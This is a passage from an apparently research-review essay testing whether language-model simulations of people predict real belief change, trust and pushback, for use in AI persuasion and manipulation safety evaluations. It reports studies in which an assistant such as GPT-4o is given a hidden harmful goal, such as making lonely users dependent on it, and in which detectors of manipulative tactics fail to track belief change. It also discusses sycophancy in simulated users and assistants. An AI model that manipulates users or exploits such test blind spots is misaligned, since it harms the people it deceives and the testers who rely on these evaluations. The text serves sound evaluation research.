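κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>).

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of replies on which the model and the poster agreed, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance, given each one's rate of yes answers. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Exactly half of these replies had succeeded, so *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.5 whatever the model's rate of yes answers, and kappa is 2*p*<sub>o</sub> − 1.

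The scores ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, which means the models agreed with the poster on 54% to 59% of the replies, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Some models yielded too often and others too rarely. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reported a changed view after about 80% of replies, and GLM-4.7 after about a third. Psychologists separate a judge's general readiness to say yes from its ability to tell the cases apart with a measure from signal detection theory:

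*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *H* is the share of successful replies that the model accepted, *F* is the share of unsuccessful ones it accepted, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A *d*′ of 0 means that the model can't tell the two kinds of reply apart. The table applies this to the error rates that Chen and colleagues report. Its last row comes from a second version of the task, in which the model predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer.

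| Model and role | Successful replies accepted | Unsuccessful replies accepted | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the poster | 84% | 75% | 0.31 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 as the poster | 57% | 44% | 0.33 |
| GLM-4.7 as the poster | 38% | 27% | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as an observer | 24% | 17% | 0.23 |

As posters, the three models differed in how much persuading they needed before they said yes. One seemed easily persuaded, one moderate and one sceptical. But they were equally good at recognising a successful reply. Shown both replies in a pair, each would pick the successful one about 59% of the time.

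The models also agreed with each other more than with the posters. Kappa between two models ranged from 0.190 to 0.548, so even the lowest value was above the best score between a model and the posters. That lowest value, for Gemini and GLM-4.7, understates their agreement, because they accepted replies at such different rates that their kappa could not have exceeded about 0.22. The figures imply that Gemini accepted roughly 97% of the replies that GLM-4.7 accepted. A tester who reruns a simulation on a second language model and gets the same ranking of arguments therefore learns little about whether people would rank them that way.

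A model that changes its mind too rarely in a balanced sample can still be far too easy to persuade with ordinary messages. GLM-4.7 appears stubborn only because half of the replies in the sample had changed the poster's mind. Presumably far fewer replies on the forum do. If one in ten did, GLM-4.7 would accept 38% of those and 27% of the rest, or about 28% of all replies, which is nearly three times the posters' own rate. Gemini would accept about 76%.

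### How good could agreement be?

A single poster's reaction is a noisy standard. The poster may never have read the losing reply, or may have been persuaded by it later in the discussion. Posters also give the same delta for a slight change of view as for a complete reversal. Someone else with the same opinion might have reacted differently.

Suppose half of the replies would each persuade 70% of people who hold the poster's view, and the other half would each persuade 30%. Two such people would agree on whether a given reply persuaded them only 58% of the time (0.7<sup>2</sup> + 0.3<sup>2</sup>), a kappa of 0.16. A real person standing in for the poster would then score slightly below GPT-5.5. A model that predicted success for every stronger reply and failure for every weaker one would agree with the poster 70% of the time and score 0.40.

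Without a second human reader for each reply, we can't tell whether 0.178 is a poor score or close to the human limit. The agreement between models is also hard to interpret, because Chen and colleagues ran them with little randomness and most gave nearly the same answers when asked again. Two models' answers would therefore differ less by chance than two people's would. The better evidence of a real difference is that people and models responded to different features of the replies.

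### The starting belief

On ChangeMyView, the original post states what the poster believes, but a persuasion test often leaves the model to invent its own starting point. A simulated person's final belief can then be wrong for two reasons:

error in final belief = error in starting belief + error in belief change.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, participants rated their agreement with a statement on a five-point scale from −2 to 2, read three comments taken from ChangeMyView, and rated it again. The researchers then simulated every participant with six language models. Each model received the comments the person had read, their familiarity with the topic, and a persona prompt with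 their demographic details and personality scores.

When the models also received the person's real starting belief, their final beliefs were close to the human ones, with an average gap of at most 0.12 of a step. Only Llama 3.3 had a statistically significant bias in one direction. When the models had to guess the starting belief from the other information, all six got both the starting and the final beliefs significantly wrong, producing too few simulated people with strong opinions.

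Much of that improvement is simple arithmetic. Someone who strongly supports basic income before reading three comments will usually still support it afterwards, so a program that just copied the starting beliefs would get many of the final ones right without knowing anything about persuasion. The experiment shows convincingly that a simulated person needs a real starting belief. It is weaker evidence that the models simulate the change itself, and several errors remained even with the right starting point:

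- Individual predictions were well off. The average distance from the person's real final belief ranged from 0.64 of a step for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.90 for Llama 3.3.
- Most models placed too many people in the neutral middle.
- Simulated people changed their beliefs more often than real people, but by smaller amounts when they did.
- Errors on one topic partly cancelled errors on another, so the average across topics looked better than the topics did separately.

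Frequent, small changes in simulated people can make a simulation underestimate risk, even when its average change is correct. Suppose a message moves 30 of 100 real people by two steps and leaves the other 70 unchanged, while in the simulation it moves 60 of 100 people by one step. The average change is 0.6 of a step in both cases. But if only people who move two steps go on to send money, the simulation misses all 30 victims.

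When Pohl and colleagues removed demographic and personality details for three of the models, accuracy didn't consistently fall, perhaps because these traits barely predicted belief change among the human participants. The traits still affected some models' simulations. In those by Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-32B, for instance, an agreeable personality predicted how beliefs would change, although it didn't in people.

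### When simulated people move and real people don't

Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, recruited 1,200 American adults for a study of environmental persuasion, of whom 1,129 remained in the analysis. They also built a simulated person from each participant's data, and another 1,200 from invented profiles. Members of all three groups either read a fixed text or had a five-round conversation with a chatbot that tried to make them more environmentally friendly. All three groups answered the same questions before and after, so the simulated people supplied their own starting beliefs. The table gives some of the average changes, converted to points out of 100.

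| Outcome | Real people | Simulated from their data | Invented personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policy | +1.4 | +5.0 | +10.1 |
| Intention to act | +0.7 | +10.7 | +18.7 |
| Commitment to green consumption | +1.7 | +13.9 | +24.6 |
| Reported plastic habits | +0.1 | −20.9 | −16.6 |

The simulated people changed their minds a great deal, while real people barely did. Using participants' own data reduced this exaggeration on the first three outcomes, but much of it remained.

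The last row covers how people already use single-use plastic, which five rounds of chat can't have changed. The real participants gave almost the same answer twice, but the simulated ones shifted by about a fifth of the scale. Doudkin and colleagues suggest that the models were giving socially desirable answers. The question serves as a negative control, like those Lin and colleagues use. Because the simulated people's answers to it changed too, the change in their intentions is not good evidence that the chatbot persuaded them.

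The simulated people also differed from their human counterparts before the chatbot started. Real participants had an average starting intention score of about 70.5 out of 100, while those simulated from their data started at 77.5. That 7-point gap is ten times the change the chatbot produced in real people. A tester who looked only at final scores could mistake the gap for persuasion.

Real people do sometimes change their minds. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI moved opinions on public policy by about 13 points. Doudkin and colleagues gave participants a short conversation about a subject on which many already had settled views, and they acknowledge that other chatbot studies have found larger effects. Their control was a fixed text that was itself persuasive, so comparing the chatbot with it would understate the chatbot's effect. The before-and-after changes in the table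 avoid that problem.

No single correction factor would fit even this one study, because policy support changed 3.5 times as much in the participants' simulated counterparts as in the participants themselves, and intentions changed about 16 times as much. These ratios become unstable when the human effect is close to zero, which is also when a false alarm is most likely.

The researchers chose their four persuasion strategies partly because they did best in a preliminary test on 15,000 simulated people. With real people, most strategies made no detectable difference. The main exception was asking people to imagine their future selves, which slightly raised their intentions when the chatbot also personalised the conversation. Some correlations between the strategies' effects on real and simulated people were strongly negative, as low as −0.97, but they deserve little weight because each was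 calculated from only four strategies.

### Persuasive features and detected tactics

If simulated people respond to different features of a message than real people do, a tester may rate the wrong persuader as dangerous. On ChangeMyView, Chen and colleagues found that longer replies and replies with links did better with both people and models. Replies that shared fewer words with the original post, which the researchers counted as more novel, had higher odds of persuading people (an odds ratio of 1.15, where 1 means no relation) but lower odds of persuading models (0.91). Confident wording helped only with people. The models were also easier to persuade when the post used "I" and "my" a lot, which made no difference for the real posters. A persuader that repeats its target's words could therefore seem more persuasive in simulation than it is with real people.

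Purely emotional replies persuaded 42% of the posters who received them, but on average only 24% of the models. This looks like an important weakness in a test of manipulation, which often works through fear or pity. But only about 1% of the replies, roughly 60, were purely emotional, so the human figure could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 54%. The evidence that models give extra weight to credibility comes from more replies. About 15% of replies combined argument, emotion and an appeal to expertise or experience, and these persuaded 57% of posters and 66% of models.

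Models sometimes respond to emotion. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found that, in conversations between people and an AI system, both were most likely to change their stance after exchanges that included the person's own stories. But a personal story can contain evidence as well as emotion, which may explain why it affects a model when a purely emotional appeal doesn't.

Pohl and colleagues studied persuasive features more directly by having participants and their simulated counterparts rank the three comments from most to least convincing. They compared each pair of rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when they are opposite and about 0 when they are unrelated. The six models' averages were between −0.04 and 0.02, so the models were essentially no better than chance at predicting which comment a particular person would find convincing.

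Part of the difficulty is that people disagreed, with some ranking a comment first that others ranked last. Each model, however, favoured much the same comments whichever person it was playing. If people agree so little, no single ranking can match many of them. A good simulation would still have to reproduce the disagreement, because a persuader gains nothing by tailoring its arguments to each target if all the targets have the same taste.

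Another approach is to leave out the simulated target and have a model look for manipulative tactics in the conversation. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested whether such detectors track real belief change. For their dataset, PUPPET, 1,035 people in America and Britain asked GPT-4o for everyday advice on topics such as loneliness, investing and data privacy. In some conditions, GPT-4o had a hidden goal, either harmful, such as making a lonely user more dependent on it, or beneficial, such as encouraging independence. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

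The researchers applied four existing detection methods, which produced nine scores for each conversation. Only one score, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with the size of the belief change, and the correlation was very weak (0.137). The scores for particular tactics and for dishonesty had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. This fits what Akbulut and colleagues found when they instructed a model to manipulate people.

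### Predicting the size of the change

Shen and colleagues then gave language models the conversation and the person's real starting belief, and asked them to predict the person's final belief. The models made this prediction as outside observers, rather than by playing the person being persuaded.

| Model | Correlation with real change | Average change predicted | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
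| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 6.1 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 5.5 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 3.2 | 21.3 |

The average real change was 3.3 points. Llama and Gemini clearly overestimated people's susceptibility, although the paper's abstract describes the models as underestimating it. DeepSeek estimated the average change most accurately but had the lowest correlation, meaning it was the worst at identifying who had changed. Adding the participants' demographic details and personality scores improved DeepSeek's correlation slightly but didn't help the other three models.

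Correlations of around 0.4 are much better than those of the tactic detectors, and they show that the text of a conversation contains information about its effect. But individual predictions remained poor. The real changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting no change for everybody would give a root-mean-square error (the measure used in the table) of about 22. GPT-4o's predictions reduced this error by roughly a tenth, and Llama's hardly at all.

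Some of that error is unavoidable because people's own ratings are inconsistent. If each rating varies at random by 10 points, the difference between two ratings varies by about 14 points (10 × √2) even when the person's opinion hasn't changed. That would account for about 40% of the variation in the PUPPET data, and even a perfect model of persuasion couldn't achieve a correlation above about 0.77. GPT-4o's 0.46 looks better compared with 0.77 than with 1, but it is still far below that limit.

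Accuracy also depended on the assistant's goal. GPT-4o's correlation rose to 0.54 when the assistant had a harmful goal and used personal information about the participant. With a beneficial goal and the same kind of information, the four models' correlations were 0.18 to 0.34. Shen and colleagues suspect that overt pressure makes the result easier to predict. If so, the predictions would be least reliable for the subtle persuaders that testers would most want to catch.

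### Why the results differ

Starting beliefs explain part of the conflict between these studies. When researchers supplied them, as Pohl and colleagues did, the average was roughly right. When simulated people produced their own, as in the environmental study, those beliefs were wrong at the start and then changed too much. But wrong starting beliefs can't explain why a simulated person would change its description of its existing habits.

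The role that the prompt gives a model probably affects how easily it is persuaded. When Chen and colleagues switched Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from playing the poster to predicting the poster's reaction, the share of replies it accepted fell from about 80% to about 20%, but its error rate hardly changed. All eight models were harder to persuade as observers. The researchers attribute this to sycophancy, since a model is under more pressure to concede when it faces an argument directly than when it comments on someone else's discussion. People, by contrast, tend to consider others easier to influence than themselves.

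The other studies show the same division between models that take part in a conversation and models that estimate someone's response. The simulated people whose views changed too much in the environmental study took part in the conversation themselves. So did the agents in *Green Bots versus Red Bots* (Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues, 2026), which ran 1,080 dialogues between agents with different personalities to imitate online influence campaigns. The dialogues reproduced patterns that theories of persuasion predict, but the agents' beliefs shifted more than people's did in the human baselines. In the studies by Pohl and by Shen, the models estimated a described person's response, and their average errors were smaller or went in both directions. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that the model's role caused the difference.

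Role-play, too, may be only part of the cause. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, the AI system talked to a person without playing a role, and its stance still changed more than the person's did. Language models may have a general tendency to give way in conversation that carries over into the roles they play.

This is a practical problem because a test with a live persuader needs a target that replies. A tester could have one model play the target and a second model, given the person's real starting belief, estimate the belief change from the transcript. That might reduce the exaggeration, but it would not help if the target's replies were already too compliant. Checking for that means looking at how simulated users behave over a whole conversation.

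The choice of language model matters too, and a tester can't predict its effect from the model's size or age. In Pohl and colleagues' comparison, the lightweight Gemini 3 Flash did at least as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and clearly better than GPT-5.2. Larger models within a family usually had smaller individual errors, but they were no less likely to be biased in one direction. Anyone reporting a result such as "simulated people are too easy to persuade" therefore has to name the model, and a tester who upgrades to a newer model has to check the result again.

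Finally, whether a simulation appears to exaggerate or understate persuasion can depend on how the outcome statement is worded. Pohl and colleagues showed half of the participants each statement in a positive form and the other half in a negative form. After reading the comments, real people lowered their support for basic income by about the same amount either way, 0.43 of a step with the positive statement and 0.36 with the negative one. Gemini 3 Flash's simulated people lowered theirs by 0.54 with the positive statement but only 0.05 with the negative one.

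The number of answer options also affects how much change a study detects. Someone who moves from 52 to 60 on a 100-point scale might tick "neutral" both times on a five-point scale, and would probably not award a delta. Comparing the size of an exaggeration across studies with different scales is therefore risky, even after converting all the results to points out of 100.

### A fair paired test

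A fair test would begin by measuring each participant's belief and giving that exact answer to the simulated counterpart. If the planned persuasion test will have to use invented starting beliefs, the tester should also run the simulation without the participants' measured beliefs, because that version's errors are the ones that will matter. Both versions should use the same language model, prompt and role as the planned test, since a good result from a model acting as an observer doesn't validate the same model as a target.

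The person and the simulated person should then see the same message and answer the same question, with half of the pairs getting the reversed wording. The messages should be newer than the model, so that it can't have seen them in training. Pohl and colleagues point out that ChangeMyView comments are public, and that training on them would tend to make their simulation look more human. The differences they found between the simulation and real people are therefore probably real, but a close match could be partly due to the model having memorized the comments.

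Some pairs should form a control group that reads a neutral text, because people's ratings drift a little when they answer the same question twice, and simulated people's ratings may drift a lot. The tester should also include a negative control, such as a question about last year's habits.

To find out how good a simulation could be, the tester needs to know how well one human predicts another. Participants could rate their belief twice before the message to show how steady their answers are, and several people with the same starting belief could read the same message. Two crude rules would provide a lower standard: predicting that nobody changes, and predicting the average change for everyone. A simulation that doesn't beat both can't identify who is susceptible, even if its average change is correct.

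Testers should compare changes in belief between simulated and real people, rather than final beliefs, which mostly reflect where people started. The average change can be the same whether many people move a little or a few move a lot, so testers should also report what share of people didn't move, what share moved far enough to matter, and how closely individual changes correlate between the simulated and real people.

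Such a test needs around 800 human participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an average error of 2 points in the simulated change, if individual errors are typically about 20 points out of 100, as in the PUPPET data. Detecting a 2-point difference in that error between persuasive and neutral texts takes roughly 3,100 participants, divided equally between the two.

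## Do simulated users behave like real users in conversation?

Unlike in a single-message test, a simulated person's small errors can accumulate in a conversation, because each reply shapes the persuader's next move. For example, if a simulated target shows polite interest in a weak argument that a real person would have objected to, the persuader will probably press the argument instead of dropping it. The rest of the conversation may then be unlike any that a real person would have had.

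Real people can also lose interest and leave. Suppose 10% of the remaining real people leave after each message from a persuader, while simulated people always stay, and the persuader makes its best argument in its tenth message. Only about 39% of the real people read it. If the argument persuades 20% of its readers, it persuades 20% of the simulated people but fewer than 8% of the real ones, even though both groups react to the argument in the same way.

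### Two ways to check a conversation

In one check, researchers give the simulated user a fixed transcript of a real conversation up to some point, ask for a judgement or the next message, and compare the answer with what the real person said or did. Both have the same history, so any difference comes from the simulated user. But because every comparison starts from a real history, the check cannot show whether the simulated user's errors would accumulate over a whole conversation.

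In the other check, the simulated user holds a new conversation from the beginning, as in a persuasion test. Real and simulated conversations soon diverge, so researchers have to compare outcomes, such as which assistant the user preferred, instead of individual messages.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran both checks alongside a human study of ordinary assistance. In the human study, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four versions of a language model, without knowing which was which, and ranked them. One was an ordinary Llama model. The researchers had trained two others on ratings people had given two years earlier, and adjusted one of those to each participant. The fourth received information about the participant in its prompt. Participants repeated this on up to four subjects, including a controversial issue and their own emotional wellbeing.

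GPT-4o then played each participant, using their demographic details, their account of their values and what they said they wanted from AI. In one condition it ranked the person's four transcripts, and in the other it held four conversations of its own and ranked those. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, on which identical rankings score 1. To estimate the highest agreement they could expect, they compared each person's ranking with the order implied by that person's scores for the four models.

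| Compared with the person's ranking | Simulated user, person's transcripts | Simulated user, fresh conversations | Person's own scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tau | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Pairs of models in the same order (approximate) | 61% | 56% | 79% |
| Same favourite | 40% | 32% | 69% |

Agreement fell by half when the simulated users held their own conversations. They named the person's favourite model 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Based on the odds that Kirk and colleagues report, always naming the most popular model would have been right about a third of the time. These simulated users therefore seem to have captured almost nothing about individual taste.

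Across all the trials, however, the models' popularity with simulated users correlated almost perfectly with their popularity with people, at 0.99 for the fixed transcripts and 0.98 for the fresh conversations. Most individual errors cancelled out, leaving a general preference for the two versions trained on people's ratings. But each correlation is based on only four models, and the simulated users who judged fixed transcripts reversed the order of the top two, which were close. The study is good evidence that simulated users can identify a clear favourite, but not that they can rank models of similar popularity or predict which people prefer which model.

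The errors cancelled out partly because the researchers shuffled the order of the models. After fresh conversations, simulated users ranked the first model in the list best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2% of the time. Real people ranked the model in each position best between 23% and 29% of the time. A tester who always listed the new persuader first could easily mistake this bias for a real preference.

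### The habits of an assistant

The simulated users also talked differently. Kirk and colleagues had another language model score users' messages from 1 to 10 on several traits. Simulated users were more sycophantic than real ones (3.4 against 1.2), sought a social relationship with the assistant more (4.4 against 2.2) and disclosed more about themselves (3.9 against 2.5). Their writing was much less natural (2.3 against 7.3), and they often recited details from their persona prompts. They often discussed universal basic income and remote work, while only real users raised abortion or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

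Most of these are the habits of a helpful assistant, carried over into the role of a user. They could make a persuasion test too easy, because a target who agrees, volunteers personal facts and wants to be friends gives a manipulator a lot to exploit.

The assistants also behaved differently with simulated users. They were more sycophantic (by 0.4 points), more specific (by 0.9) and more opinionated (by 1.3). This fits DeepMind's finding that a persuader used manipulative tactics more often with synthetic participants than with people. Each extra point of sycophancy in a user's message predicted 0.15 points more sycophancy in the assistant's next reply in human conversations, but 0.08 points less in simulated ones. These regressions can't prove that one message caused the other, but the opposite signs suggest that simulations may misrepresent how a chatbot and a user gradually influence each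 other.

Kirk and colleagues describe their simulation method as widely used but relatively naive, so a newer model or a better method might do better.

### Task success with real and simulated customers

Some conversations have an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used τ-Bench, a test in which an AI agent helps a customer change or return an order. The agent succeeds if it makes the right changes in the shop's database and gives the customer all the information they asked for. GPT-4o was the agent throughout, and either GPT-4o or a real person played the customer.

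The researchers first ran the tasks five times each with simulated customers. They then chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from those where the agent never succeeded to those where it always did. Their calibration error is

*E* = 100 × Σ *w*<sub>i</sub> |*h*<sub>i</sub> − *s*<sub>i</sub>|,

where *h*<sub>i</sub> and *s*<sub>i</sub> are the agent's success rates with human and simulated customers at difficulty level *i*, and *w*<sub>i</sub> is the share of human attempts at that level.

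The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with real customers from the United States. Its average with simulated customers was 50%, because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of tasks at each success rate from 0 to 100%. The two averages are less than 5 points apart, but the calibration error was 15.1 points because errors at different success rates partly cancelled out in the averages. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of real customers on the tasks where it had always failed with simulated ones, and with only 39.0% on the tasks where it had succeeded with simulated ones 60% of the time.

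Part of the 15.1 is probably an artefact of running each task only five times. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs, and the researchers would then have recorded its success rate as zero. Even new runs with the same simulated customers would have looked miscalibrated against the first five.

That problem can't easily explain the differences between groups, since the researchers compared every group with the same simulated results. The agent's success rate was 50.6% among white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% among Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE), with calibration errors of 11.7 and 20.3. The gap in success was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), though only 22 of the AAVE speakers were that old. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the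 calibration error was 18.9 in India, 17.6 in Nigeria and 15.6 in Kenya, compared with 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English.

The agent's success rate also depended on which model simulated the customer. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the customer raised the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. A developer could mistake a change of that size for an improvement in the agent.

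### When users object

Persuaders often disagree with the people they talk to, so a simulated target should object when a real one would. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, tested this on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Huang found 1,777 cases in which a user stated a position, the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed it, and the user replied. A simulated user based on GPT-6 Luna then wrote its own reply at the same point in each conversation. Another language model judged whether each reply pushed back, meaning that it disputed what the assistant had said or insisted on the user's position.

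Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. Luna pushed back after 27.1% of both, so it objected more often than people overall, but equally often whether the assistant agreed or disagreed with it. The difference between the two rates was about 12 points smaller for Luna than for people. It would have been only 5 to 8 points smaller if the judge had counted some of Luna's "I meant…" replies as pushback, since many of them insisted on the original point while appearing to clarify it.

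The next table divides the cases by whether a language model judged the assistant's position to be correct.

| The assistant's message | Real users who pushed back | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge, judged correct | 19% | 21% |
| Challenge, judged incorrect | 24% | 49% |
| Endorsement, judged correct | 7% | 16% |
| Endorsement, judged incorrect | 12% | 58% |

Luna mostly behaved like a fact-checker. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong.

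Like the digital twins that knew too many facts, such a target would be too hard to deceive with false claims, though much easier to mislead with true but selective facts.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 came closer to people. Both pushed back more after challenges than after endorsements, by margins similar to the human one, but they objected far too often, after 50% and 43% of challenges. Showing Luna examples of real replies didn't make it more sensitive to disagreement. Telling it to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, brought the difference in its pushback between challenges and endorsements close to the human one, but it still disputed about half of the challenges judged incorrect.

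Huang collected no new human labels, and two language models agreed only moderately on which positions were correct. The challenges also weren't randomly assigned, so users who met them may have differed from the rest. The gap between 12% and 58% in the last row is probably too large to be due entirely to these problems.

### Taking an answer on trust

A persuader also benefits when people accept what it says without checking. Rel-A.I., an earlier study, showed 50 people the beginnings of an AI system's answers to trivia questions on five subjects and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. These openings expressed strong, moderate or weak certainty. People relied on 83% to 90% of the confident answers, depending on the subject, and on 6% to 15% of the hesitant ones.

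Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, gave the same choice to several openly available language models. The closest, Mistral Small, differed from the human rates by 22.5 points on average, compared with 27.2 for always predicting the overall human average. Its estimates of the differences between subjects were off by an average of 8.3 points, compared with 4.6 for predicting no difference. Wang and Hu estimate that a second human study of the same size would differ from the first by about 3.5 points on this measure.

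Qwen 72B, a larger model, put the 15 combinations of subject and certainty in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but missed the rates by 30.9 points. It might help a tester choose which wording to try on people first, but it couldn't show how many people would trust an AI system too much. The models were fairly old and the simulated users made a single decision, so the study provides little evidence about how trust develops during a conversation.

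### Customers who don't buy

In PRISM-X and the shopping study, researchers gave people tasks. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) instead used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents looking for a partner for their adult child. In 793 of them, the customer went on to pay. Chen took 374 conversations, about half from buyers, and cut each one off at up to three points. At each point, Claude wrote the customer's next message based on the conversation so far and the customer's demographic profile.

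A language model rated the real and simulated messages for interest in buying, from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). Among people who never bought, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones, and 21.9% of real messages showed the customer considering a purchase, compared with 40.1% of simulated ones. In one case, the real customer wrote "Busy" and the simulated one asked about the price.

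The error was largest after the agent made a sales pitch, when 75% of simulated customers and 45% of real ones seemed to be considering a purchase. After a neutral question, the figures were 4.7% and 3.5%. Pitching therefore looks much more effective in tests with simulated customers than it is with real ones.

Chen then told the simulated customers that they could be uninterested, impatient or unresponsive. The table shows how far the simulated messages were above or below the real ones on the five-step scale. The last column weights the two groups by their shares of all 2,790 conversations.

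| Simulated customers | Non-buyers | Buyers | All customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona prompt | +0.40 | +0.09 | +0.31 |
| Told they may lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 | +0.02 |

The instruction may have worked better than Chen thinks, at least for the average customer. Chen concludes that it only moved the error from non-buyers to buyers, since the gap between the two groups hardly changed, but even a perfect simulation would probably show such a gap. Suppose that after the same ten messages, half of all customers would say they are busy and never buy, while the other half would ask the price and later pay. A simulator given only those messages has no way to tell the two kinds of customer apart, so it should say "busy" half the time. It would then look too interested compared with the non-buyers and too resistant compared with the buyers, which is the pattern in the second row.

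That objection doesn't affect the results for the ordinary persona prompt, whose simulated customers were clearly too interested overall. Chen's study also can't measure how often customers leave, despite its title, because it compared messages only at points where the real customer had replied. It covers one service in one country. The errors might also grow in a fresh conversation, where the agent would respond to interest that the real customer never showed.

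### What carries over to persuasion

Of these studies, only Chen's had an AI system trying to persuade the user. Huang's involves disagreement, Wang and Hu's involves trust, and the other two concern ordinary help.

Some of the faults seem to come from the language model rather than the task. Persuasion tests that use similar models and prompts will probably also show a bias towards the first option, a habit of volunteering information and lower accuracy for some groups, so testers should check for all three.

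The size and direction of an error in one setting don't predict the error in another. Simulated users were too agreeable in PRISM-X and too interested in Chen's sales conversations, but Luna and the two larger Claude models were too argumentative in Huang's test. A good result on ordinary assistance is also weak support for a persuasion test. Someone who wants help has little reason to resist, so the resistance that a persuasion test depends on may never appear in the study.

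### Simulated users built from base models

Most simulated users are AI assistants prompted to act as users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a language model prompted to role-play a user as the dominant kind of simulated user for training assistants. Developers make an assistant by training a base model, which has only learned to continue text, to follow instructions and be helpful. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) argues that this extra training causes many of the known faults in simulated users, and that testers should simulate users with the base model instead.

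Their argument treats a base model as a mixture of speakers:

*p*(*u* | *c*) = Σ *p*(*u* | *c*, *z*) *p*(*z* | *c*).

Here *u* is the next message, *c* is the conversation so far, and *z* is the kind of person who might be speaking, with the sum taken over all values of *z*. A base model has learned from the writing of a huge number of people, so it can continue a conversation as someone rude, bored or confused. Training the model to be an assistant concentrates the probability on one helpful speaker, whatever the conversation.

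*User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang et al., 2026) compared seven openly available base models with the assistants built from them, using five collections of conversations. On Reddit discussions, the base version of Qwen3-14B typically gave each word or word fragment people had written a probability of about 7.5%, while the assistant version gave it about 1.2%. The difference was much smaller for Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, at 9.3% for the base version and 7.4% for the assistant. The paper also scored how closely each model's messages, as a group, resembled human ones, where 1 means indistinguishable. Base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on three of the collections, and assistants scored substantially lower.

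In a travel-planning task, assistant models playing users expressed three to seven times as many preferences per message as people or base models did. When the other party asked how it was doing, one simulated user asked for outdoor seating and Covid precautions. A simulated target that did this would give a social engineer useful information without being asked for it.

Base models had a smaller advantage over assistant models in matching the order of users' moves, such as asking, informing and confirming. Kang compared simulated and human sequences of three moves on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. Base models scored 0.325 to 0.331 and assistant models scored 0.321 to 0.389, with the assistant version of Qwen2.5 slightly better than its base version.

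Base models sometimes produce irrelevant replies or lose track of what the user wanted. They could also show the user drift that Lin and colleagues found, because in the formula the kind of speaker depends on everything said so far. Kang and colleagues recommend keeping the speaker consistent by starting the prompt with a long life story.

To filter out irrelevant replies, an assistant model chooses one of several messages written by the base model, without rewriting it. This combination scored 0.280 on the sequences of moves, better than any single model. But it could bring back some of the assistant's habits if the assistant tends to choose the most cooperative message.

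This is good evidence that base models write more like people than assistants do, but the models only continued fixed transcripts. Kang and colleagues didn't test whether base models object, yield or pay as people do when a persuader pressures them. They also gave the assistants only a brief instruction to simulate a user, and more careful prompts might have narrowed the gap.

Researchers can also train a model on the users' side of real conversations. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that models trained this way matched human behaviour better than assistants told to play users. After such training, it may matter less whether the model started as a base model or an assistant. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) trained simulated users on the messages of particular people and compared base and assistant versions in a small trial. It used an assistant version for its main experiments because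 that version's messages were already hard to distinguish from the real person's. The training data also marked where each person had ended a conversation, so the simulated user could learn when to leave.

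## Simulated victims of phishing and scams

A simulated user can object, hesitate and lose interest as a real one would, but still behave unrealistically when a persuader asks for a password or a payment. Phishing messages pose as legitimate ones to get people to click a link, open an attachment or reveal information, and scammers use conversation to get people to take similar actions. Unlike a real victim, a language model playing one has no savings to lose, and it can often make a payment just by writing that it has paid.

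### Why a click is harder to simulate than an opinion

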